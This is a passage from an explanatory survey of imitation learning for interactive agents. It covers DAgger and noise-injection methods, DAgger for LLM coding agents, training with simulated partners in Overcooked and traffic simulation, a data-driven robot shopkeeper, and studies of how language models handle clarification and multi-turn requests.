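Engineers can also push the expert off course. Like the later noise method of Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, *DART* (2017) adds random disturbances to the expert's actions. It adjusts the size of the disturbances to match the learner's estimated errors, so the expert demonstrates how to recover from roughly the mistakes the learner would make, without the learner having to act. With a simulated humanoid, the disturbances reduced the expert's reward by 5%, while the half-trained policies that DAgger ran received 80% less reward than the expert.

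With DART, the expert still has to correct for the disturbances while demonstrating. Wang and Kantor instead add the noise after recording. They start from recorded takeovers, estimate the learner's typical error from the spread of actions it predicts along the recorded path, and generate starting points scattered roughly that far from the path. A simple program then computes a smooth route back from each point.

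On a simulated three-jointed arm, HG-DAgger reached 87.3% success after five rounds on its own and 89.3% with the generated recoveries. The average gain over all five rounds was 2.8 percentage points. In the engine room, adding the recoveries raised success after one round from 57.4% to 68.8%, with a margin of error of several points on each figure. The expert in both tasks was a planning program, so the experiments did not test the method with human takeovers. The right amount of noise changed during training. Large disturbances helped most in the first round and hurt by the fourth, when the learner was making smaller errors.

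Park and Lee (2026), in *Is Online Interaction Necessary for Recovery?*, go further and collect no new data. They slightly shift the robot's recorded joint positions in existing demonstrations and leave the rest of the scene unchanged. The learner predicts 20 actions at a time. From a shifted start, training requires only the last ten to match the demonstration, so the learner can use the first ten to return to the demonstrated path. The usual method of training with noisy inputs requires all 20 to match, even though the starting point has changed.

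Park and Lee tested six kinds of policy on 51 simulated tasks. The method raised the average success rate by 6.7 to 11.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary noise changed it by −3.1 to +3.2 points. The comparison may overstate the method's advantage, because Park and Lee report the best setting for each task.

This method relies on the surroundings not reacting. The lever would have been in the same place even if the robot's hand had been three centimetres further left. But if we shift A's car two metres forward in a log of the junction and leave B's as recorded, we create a moment that might never occur, since B would have been responding to a different approach all along. Methods that don't use the learner's own behaviour are safe and take little effort, but they cannot show how a partner would respond to that behaviour.

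### Language models that learn from language models

A language model working as an agent also changes the situations it will face. If it edits the wrong file early on, it may spend the rest of the task in states that appear in no expert's record. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) used DAgger to train two small models to fix faults in real software, with a larger model as the expert. At each turn either the small model or the expert acts, and the expert acts less often over time. Whichever model acts, the expert records what it would do at that turn, and the small model trains on those answers.

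Its main rival is *on-policy distillation*. The small model works through the task alone, and the larger one gives the probability that it would have assigned to each word or part of a word the small model wrote. Training reduces the average of

ln(small model's probability / large model's probability)

If the small model chose a word with probability 0.6 and the large model gives it 0.1, that word contributes ln 6, or about 1.8, to the distillation loss. Distillation and DAgger both train on situations that the learner reaches, but Li and colleagues see two drawbacks in distillation. It needs the expert's probabilities, which companies often do not release. Also, a weak learner soon goes wrong in a long task, so much of the expert's feedback is about attempts with no real chance of success. In DAgger, the expert takes some of the turns, which gets the work back on course.

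The table shows the percentage of 466 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of software repair, that each model solved.

| Training method | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Reinforcement learning from test results | 11.6 | 8.2 |
| Cloning the expert's successful attempts | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
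| Learner starts, expert finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| DAgger, turn by turn | 27.3 | 29.8 |

Reinforcement learning used a much smaller set of tasks, so its row is not a fair comparison. The other methods used the same training collection. Among these, DAgger beat distillation by about four percentage points for both models. Its lead was larger early in training. After about 3,000 examples, the smaller model solved 20 of 100 test problems with DAgger and 13 with distillation.

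Li and colleagues also measured how far the smaller model's choices differed from the expert's in situations the smaller model had reached itself. With cloning, the difference fell from 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to about 0.13 as training continued, while with DAgger it stayed near 0.10. This is fairly direct evidence that DAgger reduced covariate shift.

Coding agents avoid many of the difficulties that come with human experts. The expert is a program that can answer at every turn, and it answers in the same form as the learner's actions. A codebase also responds to an edit in the same way regardless of who made it.

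### When the surroundings include people

None of these learners, from the kart to the coding agents, had to deal with people who reacted to them. Kelly and colleagues stopped their road tests whenever a pedestrian or another vehicle came into the area. In the *BlenDAgger* (2026) user study, 14 non-experts corrected a robot arm, but they were its teachers rather than partners in its task. We therefore still have to judge how well DAgger works with live partners largely by reasoning from its components.

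It should still help a lot with unvisited states, because the dataset gains an answer for positions such as the one with the learner's bonnet across B's path. How much this helps depends on u, which now depends partly on the partner. The mistake does little harm if B is patient but may do a great deal if B is impatient. Mistakes may be easier to recover from in conversation than in driving, because speakers have repair as a regular way to deal with them. When a listener says "Huh?", the speaker usually needs only an extra turn or two.

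DAgger does not give the learner cues that its sensors miss. Kelly and colleagues note that a human expert has many sources of information that the learner lacks. If an expert in the passenger seat says "go" because B nodded, a learner with no camera to see the nod still cannot tell when to go, however many rounds it trains. DAgger does stop the learner from treating its own moves as evidence about B, the error Ortega and colleagues described.

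Unelicited reactions are a more complicated case. When the learner acts among people, their reactions are real, and the expert's next answer can take them into account. But each encounter reveals the reaction to only one action. Suppose the expert says "go", the learner waits, and B drives through. The dataset now has "go" as the right answer, although nobody knows whether B would have let the car through. Engineers can ask the expert about any situation they like, but B has driven off, and could probably not say reliably what they would have done anyway. The expert's advice may also be wrong for a machine, because it comes from years of being treated as a human driver. (The game-theoretic methods avoid this only by having experts on both sides.)

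Partners' behaviour may also change between rounds. Suppose that in the first round the learner is timid, pedestrians learn that they can step out in front of it, and the expert has to brake for 40% of the people waiting at the kerb. In a later round the learner is more assertive, pedestrians are more careful, and the expert brakes for only 10%. If the two rounds are the same size and nothing in the data distinguishes them, a learner trained on both will brake 25% of the time, which is too often for the pedestrians it now meets and too seldom for the earlier ones.

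The no-regret argument still largely holds, because it allows the loss function to change in any way from round to round. Averaged over the rounds, the learner does nearly as well as the best single policy would have done with the same partners. But there may be no single policy that suits all of them, in which case ε is large. The guarantee also covers only the partners the learner met during training, not those who have since grown used to the finished product.

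Engineers could discard the older rounds or give them less weight. Luijkx and colleagues give extra weight to recent failures, which helped their robot when the objects it handled changed. They did not test this with people whose habits changed. Discarding too much would also lose the old situations that stop a new policy from repeating old mistakes.

Partners keep adapting after training ends, when there may be no expert to ask. Lemmel and colleagues give the example of a robot that has run unattended for a week. Their solution is a group of networks that each receive a random part of the robot's sensor readings. If a sensor fails, the networks that do not use it can still act sensibly, and the others learn from the group's combined decision. In simulation this restored most of the lost performance. A change in pedestrians' habits would be harder to handle, because it would probably mislead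 all the networks in similar ways.

Labelling is also harder when the learner interacts with people, because the expert has to judge a moment whose meaning depends on the events around it. In the exchange where Annie asks which ones are closed, Zebrach thinks she means the shelters. An expert who labels the transcript afterwards has read Annie's correction and will write an answer about roads. If nothing up to that point had shown that she meant roads, this label trains the learner to answer from information it cannot have. Engineers could hide the rest of the transcript, but then the expert would be guessing, as Zebrach was. Labelling live is no easier, because the usual gap between turns is far too short to type an answer, and the partner will read meaning into any longer pause.

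Takeovers let the expert act at the right moment, but they change the encounter. If the learner approaches the junction hesitantly and a human then takes the wheel and drives on briskly, B reacts to the combination of the two. Engineers can infer little from that reaction about how B would respond if either the learner or the human drove the whole way.

Finally, letting the learner make mistakes can put people at risk. Falling off a racetrack in a video game harmed no one, but a half-trained car on a real street endangers people who never agreed to take part in its training. A safety driver can prevent most of the harm by stepping in early, but the earlier the driver steps in, the fewer examples there are of what follows a serious mistake.

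A trial could measure some of these effects safely, for instance with slow robots in a corridor. It would compare DAgger with behavioural cloning on the same number of expert answers, and have some partners return for every round while others met the robot only once. If DAgger's advantage were smaller with the returning partners, a likely reason would be that they had adapted between rounds. The researchers would also need to record how partners reacted to each of the robot's mistakes, because the expert cannot supply those reactions.

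## Training against simulated partners

Since an expert cannot supply a partner's reactions, engineers can build a program to stand in for the partner. The method has three steps:

1. Build one or more simulated partners, either by cloning people from a log or by letting programs teach themselves the task.
2. Let the learner practise with them by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which each attempt earns a score.
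3. Test the learner with people it has never met.

In the second step, the learner can make millions of mistakes without hurting anyone, and the simulated partner reacts to each one. This prepares the learner to interact with people only if they would react in much the same way.

Let S(π, p) be the average score that a learner with policy π earns with partner p. Training looks for the π that maximises

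J(π) = average of S(π, p) over partners p drawn from a pool P

Most of the methods below differ mainly in their pool of simulated partners, which may contain a clone of human players, the learner itself, or a large collection of other programs.

### Cooking with a clone

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, compared different partner pools in a simplified version of the cooperative video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a grid-based kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and deliver it. Each delivery earns the pair 20 points. In one of the five kitchens, Coordination Ring, the cooks walk around a narrow loop and block each other unless both go the same way. In another, Forced Coordination, they are in separate rooms, and one has to pass onions and dishes to the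 other.

In *self-play*, the learner practises with copies of itself. Self-play has produced programs that beat the best human players at Go, where an opponent's mistakes only help the program. In a cooperative game, a partner's mistakes hurt both players, and a learner that has practised only with itself is not prepared for them. It may also settle on habits that people do not share. In Coordination Ring, self-play learners usually kept to one direction and repeatedly bumped into people who had chosen the other, until the people gave way.

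Carroll and colleagues recorded between 12 and 17 games by pairs of people in each kitchen and divided the recordings in two. They cloned a practice partner from one half and a test partner from the other. The self-play learners did very well with their own copies but much worse with the test partner, where they struggled to match even a policy trained by plain behaviour cloning. A learner that had trained with the practice partner did much better with the test partner than the self-play learners did.

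Sixty people then each played with one type of learner. The learner that had practised with a clone scored highest in three kitchens and was roughly level with the best self-play method in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than when it played with the test clone. That analysis excludes 41 games in which people seemed to be testing the program's limits instead of cooking. With those games included, the advantage over ordinary self-play just missed significance (p = 0.06).

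Carroll and colleagues suspect that the advantage shrank because people worked out how to get good results from the self-play learners. In a cramped kitchen, these learners always carried the soup to the counter by the same route, even when someone was standing in the way. People noticed and moved out of the way, but the test clone could not learn to do so.

### A pool of self-taught partners

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) replaced the clone with a pool of programs. In Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), the paper's method, 32 programs first learn the game by self-play. Each starts from different random numbers, so they develop different habits. FCP keeps three versions of each program: untrained, half-trained and fully trained. The learner then practises with all 96, which no longer change. It has to go clockwise with some partners and anticlockwise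 with others, and to cope with partners that play badly.

The less skilled versions made a large difference. With a clone of human players as the test partner, the FCP learner and its partner delivered 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when the pool contained only fully trained programs. With an untrained partner, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. Enlarging the pool from 4 programs to 32 raised the score from 8.4 soups to 10.6, but 128 programs raised it only to 10.8.

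In a study with 114 people, FCP also produced more soups than learners trained through self-play or with a clone. People preferred it to the clone-trained learner, though the preference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). FCP may have done better partly because it used both cooking pots about equally, as people did, while the other learners strongly favoured one.

The comparison put cloning at some disadvantage, because Strouse and colleagues had only five recorded games per kitchen and reserved half of the data for the test clone. They also expect that a more complicated game could require an unrealistically large pool of simulated partners.

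A pool of self-taught programs can also lack strategies that people like but that earn fewer points. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where tomato soup takes more steps than onion soup, so every program in the pool learns to make onion soup. When an FCP learner is paired with someone who prefers tomatoes, it spoils that person's soup. More self-play would not help, because onion soup would still earn more points.

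### Putting human recordings back

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, retested both approaches and got a different result. They used a standard kitchen called Counter Circuit and a new one where cooks could make onion or tomato soup and one wrong ingredient could ruin the dish.

The GAMMA method trains a model that generates new partners. One part compresses a recorded game into 16 numbers that describe a player's style. The other part uses those numbers and the game so far to predict what a player with that style would do next. Choosing new numbers produces a new partner, whose style may fall between those of two recorded players. The recordings can come from people, self-taught programs or both. If engineers have only a few human recordings, they can first train the model on games played by programs, then adjust it to the human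 games and choose styles close to the human average.

The table shows the average scores when 80 people played with the resulting learners. "Varied pool" is a version of FCP whose training rewards the programs for behaving differently from each other.

| Practice partners | Human recordings? | Counter Circuit | Two-soup kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCP pool | No | 26 | 34 |
| Varied pool | No | 76 | 64 |
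| Clone | Yes | 54 | 85 |
| GAMMA, from the FCP pool | No | 58 | 65 |
| GAMMA, from the varied pool | No | 81 | 88 |
| GAMMA, from human games | Yes | 60 | 78 |
| GAMMA, from the varied pool and human games | Yes | 91 | 93 |

The clone beat FCP in both kitchens, reversing the earlier result. The varied pool beat the clone in Counter Circuit, where there are fewer ways to go wrong, but lost to it in the two-soup kitchen. The mixture of programs and human recordings scored highest in both kitchens, though its lead over the plain clone in the two-soup kitchen could easily have been due to chance.

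For the new kitchen, Liang and colleagues collected only 38 human recordings of about 400 steps each, or roughly 40 minutes of play in total at the speed of Carroll's game. With so little data, how the model is adjusted matters. In earlier tests in the two-soup kitchen, adjusting only the part of the model that predicts actions gave a score of 104, while adjusting the whole model gave 34. Liang and colleagues think the whole model had fitted too closely to a few recordings. In later simulations, stronger limits on how far the model could change largely fixed this problem.

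GAMMA also depends on what the pool contains. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) introduced CoMeDi, a method that trains programs to have incompatible habits. In that paper's user study, CoMeDi slightly outscored an expert human partner, and people followed several different conventions. But in Liang's two-soup kitchen, the partners in the CoMeDi pool never discovered tomato soup. Using GAMMA to generate more partners from that pool raised the score only from 27 to 35.

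### More kitchens instead of more partners

Carroll and colleagues considered another reason why practising with a clone might help. A clone behaves more erratically than a program trained by self-play, so the learner meets more situations, whether or not the clone resembles a person. They thought this unlikely to explain their results, but suggested testing it by training one learner through self-play in many kitchens.

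Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, tried this with a program that can generate about 10¹⁷ kitchens. Their learner trained only with itself and never saw the standard kitchens during training. When 80 people played with it in two of the standard kitchens, it scored higher than an FCP learner that had trained in them. It scored lower than E3T, a self-play method that makes the practice partner act partly at random, but people rated it the better partner and collided with it least often. Jha and colleagues observed that it tended to get out of people's way even when this meant scoring fewer points.

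But self-play in many kitchens doesn't eliminate private habits. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which two players have to meet at one of two goals. A learner trained like Jha's coped well when only the goals moved. When its partner was also unfamiliar, it scored about half as much as a learner that had practised with a pool of partners in many layouts.

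In Overcooked, Zhang and colleagues combined the two kinds of variety and also trained the learner to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later, which requires it to anticipate its partner. When 73 people played with six types of learner, the new one scored highest, and people found it the most adaptable. It appeared to judge how skilled its partner was. For example, with two onions in one pot and one in another, it tended to fill the fuller pot if its partner was a beginner. With a well-trained partner, it put its onion in the nearer pot and left the partner to add another.

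None of the learners that people interacted with in these two studies had trained on human recordings. The studies show how well learners can perform without such data, but not whether adding some would have helped.

Programs also still score lower with people than with other programs. In a 40-person study, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) attributes the gap to differences in people's experience of the game. Most of these experiments involve only two players. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) also tests teams of two people and one program. This is closer to the situation on a pavement, where the learner has to adapt to people who are also adapting to each other.

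### People learn during the game

People change how they play from game to game, while a cloned partner follows the same policy in every game. In Liang's study, scores rose as people played more games, and about half of the players described themselves as new to Overcooked. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports that pairs of people also improved from one game to the next as they developed shared strategies. When people played with an AI, they tended to take over the deliveries and leave the onions to it, although this made no visible difference to the total score.

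If the practice partner cannot learn, training does not reward the learner for teaching it anything. Suppose a cook takes ten steps to show a partner a faster way of passing onions over the counter, and a person would then save two steps on each of the next 20 onions, for a net gain of 30 steps. With a clone whose behaviour never changes, the demonstration would only waste ten steps, so reinforcement learning would discourage it. Carroll and colleagues note that their own learner could not discover how to benefit from people's ability to adapt.

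A partner that never learns is also a misleading test. It underrates learners with odd but predictable habits, because people would get used to them. It can also overrate learners that have practised with a similar clone. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, their mixed method had no great advantage over the clone-trained learner with a test clone, but scored much higher with people in Counter Circuit. They believe the clone-trained learner had learned to exploit how clones play, so they relied on tests with people to judge it.

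Tests with clones are still common because they are easier to run than tests with people. *BCR-DRL* (Hao, Nakisa and colleagues, 2024) reports a gain of about 20% in Overcooked, measured entirely in simulation with cloned players. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (2022) deliberately uses a simulated human to separate the quality of its human models from people's ability to adapt. This is reasonable for studying the models, but it leaves out human adaptation, which matters a great deal in real cooperation.

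Giving the simulated partner a memory would help, but engineers would need recordings that show people learning. A one-minute game may be too short to show this, and *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) uses four-minute games partly for this reason. The recordings would also have to include people getting used to machines, because people may adapt differently to a machine than to each other.

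### Traffic that reacts

For self-driving cars, engineers can replace replayed traffic with models that control the other road users. The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge ranks such models. Each model receives about a second of recorded traffic and produces 32 versions of the next eight seconds, for up to 128 road users at once. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how probable the real traffic would be if the simulated versions were typical. Collisions and leaving the road each make up a quarter of the score. The rest covers features such as speed, distance to other road users and running red lights.

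Pei, Shi and Shen (2025), in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, took first place when they submitted their model, with a score of 0.7858. They trained it in four stages:

1. The model learns by behaviour cloning to choose each road user's next movement from a fixed list, much as a language model chooses the next word.
2. It then controls the traffic itself. At each step, training looks at the movements the model considers most likely and treats the one that keeps closest to the recorded path as the right answer.
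3. The model simulates whole scenes and receives the challenge's own score as a reward. Training encourages the choices behind scenes that score above 0.77 and discourages the others. A penalty stops the model from moving too far from the version it started with.
4. It repeats the second stage, to recover any human-like behaviour that it lost while pursuing the reward.

The second and third stages are forms of *closed-loop fine-tuning*, because the model trains on the consequences of its own movements. The second resembles DAgger, with the log replacing the expert. This addresses the build-up of small errors, but the recorded path may no longer be right if the other cars have also moved differently.

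The gains are small. The model scored 0.7814 after cloning alone, and a rival entry that added only the second kind of training scored 0.7846. *RLFTSim* (2026) also uses the challenge's score as a reward, and an earlier version reached 0.7844.

At one simulated junction, Pei and colleagues' model produced a cautious version, in which cars slowed down and negotiated, and a bolder one, in which they kept going. A learner practising in such traffic would meet both patient and impatient versions of driver B. But the challenge compares the model with what people did around other people. It does not test how the simulated cars react to a machine that stops for 11 seconds beside a family at the kerb, so a model could score well and still get that reaction wrong.

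Self-play can also produce driving policies without any human trajectories. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025) describes Apple's GIGAFLOW, a simulator in which a policy learned from 1.6 billion kilometres of driving among copies of itself. The policy then outperformed earlier systems on three benchmarks. These results are strong evidence of driving skill but weaker evidence of coordination with people, because the other vehicles in those benchmarks replayed recordings or followed programmed rules.

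Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-Compatible Driving Partners through Data-Regularized Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, kept self-play close to human driving. They first cloned a policy from 30 minutes of human demonstrations. The learner then practised by self-play, with a penalty for choosing differently from the clone:

objective = reward − λ × difference from the clone

If λ is zero, this is ordinary self-play, and if λ is very large, the learner copies the clone. With a small penalty, the learner reached its destination in 93% of scenes and collided in 3%, while driving more like people. The penalty in Pei and colleagues' third stage works similarly. They got their best score with a medium penalty, but penalties ten times weaker or stronger gave only slightly lower scores.

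### Can a learner do without human logs?

The Overcooked studies show that human logs are not always necessary for coordination. Learners that had never seen a recording of a person worked well with strangers, and with enough variety in training they sometimes outperformed learners that had practised with clones of human players. Human data still played a part, since Strouse and colleagues used such a clone to help decide which learners to test on people, and every later team could build on the findings of earlier user studies.

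Overcooked also makes it easy to discover a partner's convention. Players in Coordination Ring can circulate in only two directions, and a partner's first few steps show which one they prefer. A learner that has practised with both can watch and then go the same way. If watching takes three steps of a 200-step game, the learner loses little.

Drivers at a junction have only a few seconds to work out what another driver means, and a wrong guess can cause a crash. If flashing headlights means opposite things in two towns, self-play may produce either convention or neither. Training with a varied pool of simulated partners could prepare the learner for both meanings, but it could not show which is more common in a particular town. That information has to come from people, though engineers could ask local drivers or write down a rule instead of using logged trajectories.

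Human data is therefore most useful when a convention is arbitrary, the encounter is short and a mistake has serious consequences. It is also needed when people want something the score doesn't measure, as the cook who preferred tomatoes did. Liang's results fit this explanation, because a clone was more useful than a varied pool only in the kitchen with two soups. But two kitchens are too few to establish a general pattern, and they differed in other ways.

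### A clone has the gaps of its log

If the simulated partner comes from a log, it can pass on all three gaps to the learner.

Recall the invented junction where the log omits B's nod, and B yields in 95% of the encounters in which A goes. A clone of B will therefore yield 95% of the time to any car that sets off. With the earlier payoffs (2 points for going first, 1 for going second and −10 for a crash), always going appears to earn the following in practice with the clone:

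0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 10 = 1.4 points

That is more than the 1 point for waiting, so the learner always goes. But real drivers would yield only 57.5% of the time, and if every failure to yield led to a crash, the learner would actually earn

0.575 × 2 − 0.425 × 10 = −3.1 points

A plain copy of A would cause fewer crashes, because it would go in only half of the encounters. Practising with the clone has doubled the number of crashes.

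Unvisited states affect the clone as well as the learner. Carroll and colleagues' clones sometimes got stuck, for instance by repeatedly walking into each other, and the researchers had to add a rule that made a clone act at random after three steps in the same place. In another test, they gave a planning program one clone as its model of the partner, then paired the planner with the other clone, and the two often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game. Reinforcement learning can make such errors more harmful because it searches for whatever earns points, including situations in which the clone behaves unrealistically well.

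The clone's reactions to a machine are also extrapolations, because its training data contains only people interacting with people. This gap in the data can be easy to overlook because the simulator produces a reaction every time.

Carroll and colleagues suggest applying DAgger to the simulated partner. Engineers would let people play with the current learner, add those games to the data, retrain the clone, and then let the learner practise with it again. No expert has to label anything, because the clone's correct output is whatever people do in these games. The new games would show how people react to this particular learner, but they would still lack any cue that the recording equipment misses. Each round would take a few minutes of volunteers' time in Overcooked, but on the road it would mean sending an unfinished learner out among real drivers, which engineers had hoped to avoid by using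 a simulator.

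## Learning conversation from recorded talk

Large language models learn mainly from written records, yet they can hold long conversations with strangers. This makes them the strongest challenge to the claim that fitting a log does not teach a learner to interact. But companies also train these models in other ways, so it is hard to tell what the records contributed. An older robot experiment is a simpler test because the robot learned only from a log of human encounters.

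### A robot shopkeeper

Liu (2017), in *Data-Driven HRI*, describes how a humanoid robot called Robovie learned to sell cameras. In a laboratory arranged as a shop, four people took turns as the shopkeeper and ten played customers, for 178 encounters in all. Ceiling sensors tracked where everyone stood and walked. People touched a phone screen at the start and end of each utterance, and software transcribed what they said. The robot then learned in five steps:

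1. A program groups the shopkeepers' utterances into 166 clusters with similar wording, and picks a typical utterance from each for the robot to speak.
2. It finds the usual stopping places and walking routes, and labels how the two people are standing, for example face to face or with the shopkeeper presenting a particular camera.
3. It pairs each customer action with the shopkeeper action that followed. The situation includes the customer's words and both people's positions. The action is an utterance cluster plus an arrangement to move into.
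4. It trains a naive Bayes classifier, which estimates how often each feature of a situation accompanied each of 467 shopkeeper actions. The classifier combines these estimates as if the features were independent and picks the most probable action.
5. In the shop, the robot detects a customer's action, chooses a response, waits about as long as the human shopkeepers did, and then speaks and moves.

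This is behaviour cloning, and nobody had to label the data or write any dialogue. Seventeen new people each visited the robot's shop eight times. An independent coder judged 1,281 of the robot's responses and found 84% acceptable. The software transcribed a smaller share of the customers' utterances correctly. It often transcribed "this camera" as "scammer", but the training data contained the same error, so the robot still answered the question.

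On logged encounters held back from training, the classifier picked the shopkeeper's actual action only 26% of the time. Many of its other choices were just as good, because different clusters could contain ways of saying the same thing, such as that a camera had a five-times zoom. The service was mostly good despite the low score, whereas the driving planners could score well on the log and still drive badly.

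Liu sorted the 201 errors into 13 causes, including these eight:

| Cause | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rare or absent in the log | 54 | A customer asks whether one camera is better than another |
| Speech recognition | 44 | "Colors" becomes "calories" |
| No memory of earlier turns | 23 | The robot keeps offering help to someone who has declined it |
| Wrong guess about where the customer is going | 17 | The robot thinks a customer is leaving |
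| Customers treat a robot differently | 7 | A customer asks a question from across the room |
| Timing | 7 | The customer speaks again before the robot has replied |
| Requests to repeat or confirm | 5 | A customer asks the robot to say something again |
| Pointing or gaze | 4 | A customer asks the price of "this camera over there" |

More encounters would help with the largest group. Liu estimates that the robot needs about five examples of each behaviour. More encounters would not help with pointing, because the sensors did not record it.

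Requests to repeat are an example of unelicited reactions. Customers had no trouble understanding the human shopkeepers, so the log contained no examples of how to repeat something, but the robot's synthetic voice was sometimes hard to follow. Customers also called a human shopkeeper over before asking about a camera, whereas they often questioned the robot from a distance. These two groups account for only 12 errors, but Liu had asked people to avoid topics such as haggling, so unexpected behaviour would be more common in a real shop.

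### Errors with no recovery to copy

Ravishankar, Doering and Kanda, in *Analysis of Robot Errors in Social Imitation Learning*, re-examined 272 encounters from this experiment. They found six recurring errors:

- The robot walks off to a camera without answering the customer's greeting or question.
- It greets the same customer again, sometimes three or four times.
- It answers from beside a different camera, so the customer cannot tell which one it is describing.
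- It says goodbye to a customer who is still browsing.
- It leaves in the middle of a conversation.
- It gives a wrong answer or none.

The early goodbye usually followed a customer's "thank you", which the robot apparently treated as a sign that the customer was leaving. Some customers then left with questions still unanswered. As with Emilie and the museum robot, people made sense of what the machine had said, and the encounter went in a direction nobody had intended.

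Ravishankar and colleagues argue that errors like these do not occur between people, so the log contains no examples of recovery for the robot to imitate. People do misunderstand each other and clear it up, but a human shopkeeper is unlikely to offer help four times to someone who keeps declining. They therefore want robots to detect errors and recover from them during the encounter, using the customer's reaction as a signal. They suggest reinforcement learning as one way to do this.

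Their analysis combines results from Liu's robot and a simpler version that copied the most similar moment in the log, so it does not show how often the better robot made each error. Kyoto University's *Dataset* provides 200 of the trials, with labels for each error and the customer's response to it. Unlike the original log, it records how people react to this robot. But it contains few good recoveries by the robot, because the customers did much of the repair themselves. Liu reports that when customers repeated or rephrased a question, the robot usually answered correctly the second time.

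### What language models learn from text

A language model's first stage of training is also a form of behaviour cloning. The model learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, from the text before it. The text includes questions and answers, thanks, apologies, and misunderstandings that people then correct. Unlike Liu's classifier, the model can also use what was said many turns earlier.

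Companies then usually train the model on example conversations, which is more cloning, and on preferences between replies. In one version of preference training, the model writes its own replies and a second model, trained on earlier preferences, scores them. Another version, direct preference optimisation, uses stored pairs of better and worse replies. The first version lets the learner act, but such training typically optimises one reply at a time, as Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues point out in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023). It does not take account of what the user would say next.

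"Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations" compared people and models on *grounding*, the work of establishing that both sides understand each other. The conversations were recordings of emotional support, language teaching and requests for charity donations. Given each conversation up to a human turn, GPT-3.5 wrote its own next turn. Its turns were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to ask for clarification, ask a follow-up question or acknowledge what the other person had said. In the support conversations, people asked follow-up questions in 28% of their turns and GPT-3.5 in 11%.

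This gap did not come only from the text. An OpenAI model trained by an older procedure asked follow-up questions in 29% of its turns. Shaikh and colleagues then trained an open model. Training on example conversations had no detectable effect on whether the model used these moves where people had, but more preference training made its use of them match people's less. In the preference data, 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. An answer may well look more helpful than a question to a judge who sees only one reply.

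### Does the model check what the user means?

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined real chats between users and models. Users asked for clarification in 6% of their turns, and models did so in 2% of theirs. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns, compared with 3% in a set of conversations where a human played the assistant.

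The human assistants and the models both asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, so the rate of questions alone cannot explain why users of the models had to correct so much more. The human assistants also handled a narrower range of tasks. But trouble did tend to continue in the chats. In one collection, 12% of opening messages showed trouble, and after a message that showed trouble, the next one did too 30% of the time.

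Shaikh and colleagues turned the chats into a test called RIFTS. Models should ask a question when the user's first message is likely to lead to trouble or further requests, and otherwise just answer. Models from 2024 and early 2025 averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from guessing. They did well when no question was needed (96%) but almost never asked one when it was (2%). The test is strict. When a user asks what causes tailbone pain, for example, a model that gives a useful list of causes would fail because it did not ask for details.

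A program trained on the chat logs could predict some of this trouble from the first message alone. When Shaikh and colleagues used its predictions to tell a small model when to ask, the model's score rose to 54%. The logs therefore contained information about when to ask that ordinary training had not taught the models to use.

Later models vary widely in how often they ask questions. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) tested whether models could work out which item a description referred to. GPT-5-mini asked for clarification in 6% of the easiest cases and 17% of the harder ones. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), which used simulated office work, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Claude did better than GPT-5.2 with fewer questions, so asking more often does not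 always improve results.

### When a request arrives in pieces

People often explain what they want bit by bit. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tests how language models handle this, using 600 tasks that include programming, database queries and simple mathematics. In one task, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he will take to have 60. In the split version, a second language model plays the user. It first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then adds at most one fact per turn.

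A model that answers before the melting is mentioned will give three hours. The right answer is five, because eight snowballs melt every hour, leaving a net gain of only 12 per hour. The model then has to abandon an answer that is already part of the conversation.

On average, 15 models did 39% worse on the split tasks than with the full instruction. When they received all the pieces at once as a list, they kept 95% of their full-instruction performance, so the rewording was not the main problem. On the split tasks, their best runs got somewhat worse, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Laban and colleagues found that the models tended to answer too early, fill in missing details with assumptions, and then rely on their earlier answers. Repeating every fact at the end raised GPT-4o's score from 59 to 77, still well below the 93 it scored with the full instruction.

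This resembles covariate shift, since the model's own mistake becomes part of the situation it has to respond to. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by replacing a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and having it write the final answer again. About half of the failed conversations with a right-or-wrong answer then succeeded, but 15% of the successful ones failed. Removing the replies helped most in tasks that involved calling software functions. It hurt in programming, perhaps because earlier drafts were useful there.

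The average gain across all tasks was 2.7 points out of 100, so the model's own words explain only part of the loss. The experiment also kept the user's messages unchanged, as in replayed traffic, so it cannot show how a user would have reacted to different replies.

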